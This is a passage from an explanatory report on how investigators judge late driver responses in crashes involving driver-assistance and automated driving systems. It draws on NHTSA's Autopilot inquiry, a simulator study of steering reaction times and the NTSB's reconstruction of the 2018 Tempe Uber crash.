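A UN working-group proposal would leave manufacturers more freedom. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it would treat the competent and careful driver as a general standard of comparison, and manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. The proposal would not presume that any one approach is better. Benchmarks could then suit particular situations, but two manufacturers could compare their systems with very different careful drivers. An investigator who borrowed such a benchmark would have to check which drivers it represented and whether they had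 been supervising automation when it failed.

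## Judging lateness after a real crash

After a crash on a public road, an investigator has to work backwards from the impact using whatever the car recorded, whereas an experimenter knows when the automation failed and can film the driver's eyes and hands.

### What the car records

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data from around a crash. In the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the factory-fitted modules saved between 8 and 15 seconds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The company testing the car had added logs and cameras that covered the whole trip, but investigators can rarely count on having that much data.

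A United Nations rule that came into force in October 2022 requires newly built cars to record what their driver-assistance systems did in the five seconds before a collision, as Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. The recording should show whether the automation was on, but it may not go back far enough to include the start of the problem.

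Manufacturers don't hear about every crash. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely receives crash data only when the airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also stop the data from getting through.

None of these sources records when the driver noticed the danger. A driver who saw the hazard and waited three seconds to brake can leave the same brake signal as one who has just looked up. Video of the driver's face is mostly useful for showing when the driver had not yet noticed, since someone looking down at a phone has probably not seen the hazard. It is weaker evidence that a driver did notice, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

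### The last second in the Autopilot crashes

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its inquiry EA22-002 into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after reviewing 956 crashes. According to the closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 consisted of 211 frontal collisions with something in the car's path, 145 departures from slippery roads, and 111 road departures after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

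For 109 of the frontal collisions, the investigators had enough data to estimate how long the hazard had been in view.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

In the first two groups, which make up more than half of the crashes, a five-second record would have missed the moment the hazard came into view.

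The investigators could also identify what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered less than one second before the crash or not at all.

This second is easily confused with the one-second guideline, but NHTSA counted it back from the impact, whereas a response time runs forward from a start point. Suppose two drivers both brake 0.8 seconds before impact, which puts both within the 82%. The first driver's hazard came into view 1.5 seconds before impact, so that driver responded in 0.7 seconds, which is quick. The second driver's hazard came into view 10 seconds before impact, so the response took 9.2 seconds. A third driver, who took 4.8 seconds to brake for a hazard that came into view 6 seconds before impact, would fall outside the 82% because they braked 1.2 seconds before impact.

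The figures are still good evidence that most of these drivers did very little until just before the crash. Both percentages describe the same 135 incidents, so in at least 60% of them the driver neither braked nor steered before the final second. But the sample contains only crashes, not cases where drivers stopped in time with Autopilot on, so it cannot show how often supervising drivers respond late.

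Response time is a poor measure for the other two kinds of crash. On slippery roads, the car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so the decision to use Autopilot there probably mattered more than the driver's reactions. In the inadvertent disengagements, the driver's own steering had cancelled lane centring while cruise control stayed on. NHTSA analysed 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the disengagement. These drivers may not have known that they now had to steer, so timing their response from the disengagement could be misleading.

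### From "visible" to "an attentive driver would have acted"

NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the frontal collisions or make them less severe. This is hard to dispute for the crashes where the hazard was visible longest. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, a driver must start braking at least 1.9 seconds before the projected impact to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. A driver who can see the obstacle from 10 seconds away therefore has 8.1 seconds to start braking, compared with 3.1 seconds from 5 seconds away and 0.1 seconds from 2 seconds away. The time available to drivers in the 42 crashes in the 2-to-5-second group may therefore have ranged from almost none to ample.

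Hindsight can also lead a reviewer to measure the driver's response time from too early a point. The reviewer knows which vehicle the car is going to hit and can trace it back to the first frame of video in which it appears. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y struck the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. That may well be right, but a lorry near a junction can be in view long before it begins to turn, and the driver has less time to respond if that time is measured from the start of the turn.

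Some drivers may also have recognised the hazard and waited for the car to brake, as some on Volvo's test track probably did. Waiting could explain a response that came a second or two late. It is a less convincing explanation when the hazard had been in view for ten seconds, although a driver who trusts the system completely might wait that long.

NHTSA blamed the late responses on Autopilot's design as well as on careless drivers. It found that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and that people had crashed despite passing the car's own engagement checks. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and its lane centring switched off when the driver tried to adjust the steering. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring and then resumed it without further action from the driver. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and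 that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much. On this reasoning, a pattern of late responses is evidence of a defect in the car.

According to NHTSA, Tesla describes Autopilot as a Level 2 system that works under the driver's direct supervision. In December 2023 the company nevertheless recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. It accepted that the system's controls may not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, and offered a remedy meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car is in.

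NHTSA's phrase "foreseeable misuse" implies that Tesla should have designed for the misuse, whereas "misuse" alone suggests that the driver is at fault. When NHTSA closed the inquiry, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

### The reaction request point and hands-on time

Investigating authorities often ask an accident reconstruction expert whether a driver could have avoided a collision. In the method Paula and colleagues describe, the expert first identifies the reaction request point, the moment when the driver must have recognised the danger. The expert then works out whether the crash would still have happened with the reaction time of an ideal driver, who is neither distracted nor inattentive. If the real driver took longer to react, the expert can infer inattention, which may increase the driver's share of the fault.

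The usual reaction times come from manual driving. In an urgent and surprising event, experts expect drivers to take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to steer and 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to brake. Paula and colleagues tested whether the steering range also applies to drivers supervising automation.

The researchers first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road. In tight bends the cars could run wide into the oncoming lane, because regulations cap the sideways acceleration from lane centring at 3 metres per second squared. They then reproduced this behaviour in a simulator with 32 drivers. After 8.7 kilometres without a fault, the car entered a bend with a radius of 190 metres. Under the cap, it could take this bend at no more than about 24 metres per second (86 km/h), and it was going too fast to stay in its lane. Another car was coming the other way, and no warning appeared until 0.35 seconds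 after the driver's car had crossed the centre line.

One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, was steering by hand. The other 31 drivers all entered the oncoming lane, where they spent an average of 1.9 seconds and travelled 40 metres.

Paula and colleagues set the reaction request point at the moment the left front tyre touched the centre line, because the drivers reported realising that they had to act when the car was close to the line or about to cross it. Reaction time is therefore measured from when the car starts to leave the lane, so a driver who reacts only after that point cannot stay in it. The point may also be slightly too late. The median driver's hands began to move only 0.3 seconds after it, and the spread of the times suggests that several drivers moved within 0.2 seconds, probably in response to something they had seen before the crossing.

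The researchers divided the steering reaction into three parts.

| Part of the reaction | Average | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the information, until the hands begin to move | 0.37 s | 0.25–0.49 s |
| Moving the hands to the wheel and starting to steer ("hands-on time") | 0.44 s | 0.34–0.54 s |
| Turning the wheel to its largest angle | 0.65 s | 0.59–0.71 s |
| Total | 1.46 s | 1.18–1.74 s |

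The total therefore differs from the time drivers took to start steering, which averaged about 0.8 seconds. Under a one-second cutoff, the average driver would count as responding immediately if response time ends when steering starts, but late if it ends when the driver finishes turning the wheel.

The choice of range could affect how a court divides blame. If a driver finishes turning the wheel 1.5 seconds after crossing the line, an expert using the manual range would find at least 0.3 seconds of unexplained delay, while one using the new range would find none.

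Even the new range is too narrow to serve as a limit for careful drivers, because its ends are sums of confidence limits. Those limits describe how precisely the study measured the typical driver, not how much drivers differ. If the three parts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 0.4 seconds, and roughly a quarter of these undistracted drivers would have taken longer than 1.74 seconds.

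How to judge hands-on time is a legal question that measurement cannot settle. Of the 31 drivers, 29 had their hands on or between their knees when the car reached the line. The simulated system, like real ones under the European rules, let them keep their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before asking them to touch it. A court could treat the extra 0.44 seconds as the normal result of using such a system, or decide that a careful driver would have kept hold of the wheel.

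Paula and colleagues think experts should allow for hands-on time. They also suggest raising the lower end of the standard steering range from 0.6 to 0.84 seconds for drivers whose hands were already on the wheel. The evidence for this change is thin, since only two of the 31 drivers had their hands at the wheel.

The same 32 people also experienced phantom braking with a lorry behind them, and could override it only by pressing the accelerator. Seven pressed it before the car stopped. Nine never moved their foot, seven braked, and nine put their foot on the accelerator without pressing it. Half of the drivers had read instructions explaining what to do, but they did no better than the rest. An expert who assumes an ideal driver would have accelerated sets a standard that most of these drivers did not meet.

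### The Tempe crash

In 2018 Uber was testing a developmental automated driving system in modified Volvos. Each car had an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and intervene, much like a supervising driver at Level 2. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's logs and a camera facing the operator. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, steered 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The table shows how long her response took from each possible start point.

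| Time before impact | Event | Time until the operator steered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system first detects Herzberg | 5.6 s |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a bend, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look | 3.9 s |
| About 2 s | Herzberg first appears on the forward video | About 2 s |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for a second without alerting the operator | 1.2 s |
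| About 1 s | The operator looks up | About 1 s |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds | 0.2 s |

Under a one-second cutoff measured from the alert, this response counts as immediate, which would be an absurd judgment of a driver who had not looked at the road for five seconds.

The NTSB gave most weight to the moment when the car left the bend. Drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the system first detected her. The NTSB also distrusted the forward video, because the road was much easier to see at night than it appears in the recording. After viewing the footage, Tempe's police chief had said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid, but her department later concluded that it was avoidable.

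A visibility test can also overstate how early a driver could have seen a hazard. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards the site at 5 mph and could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away. At the car's speed before the crash, that distance would have given the operator almost ten seconds to respond, but the officer was looking for a pedestrian.

According to the NTSB, the car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This figure seems cautious, because it appears to come from subtracting all of the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, instead of half. The formula for the last effective moment gives about 2.6 seconds for the car's speed and distance, assuming instant braking. The operator looked up about 2.9 seconds after the bend, so she was too late to stop by either figure, even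 with no allowance for reaction time.

But the car may not have needed to stop to avoid the collision. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had disabled. Braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave Herzberg time to move out of the way. A deadline based on stopping the car can therefore be too early when the person in the road is moving. This makes little difference to the verdict here, because a driver who looks up one second before impact has almost no time left to brake after reacting.

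The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. But the NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight and a lack of measures against complacency. Months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators.

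The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and American law bars any use of its accident reports in a civil suit for damages. The parties would presumably need their own experts to rebuild the timeline from the logs and video.

Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she had told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence can become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether an attentive operator would have acted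 in time.
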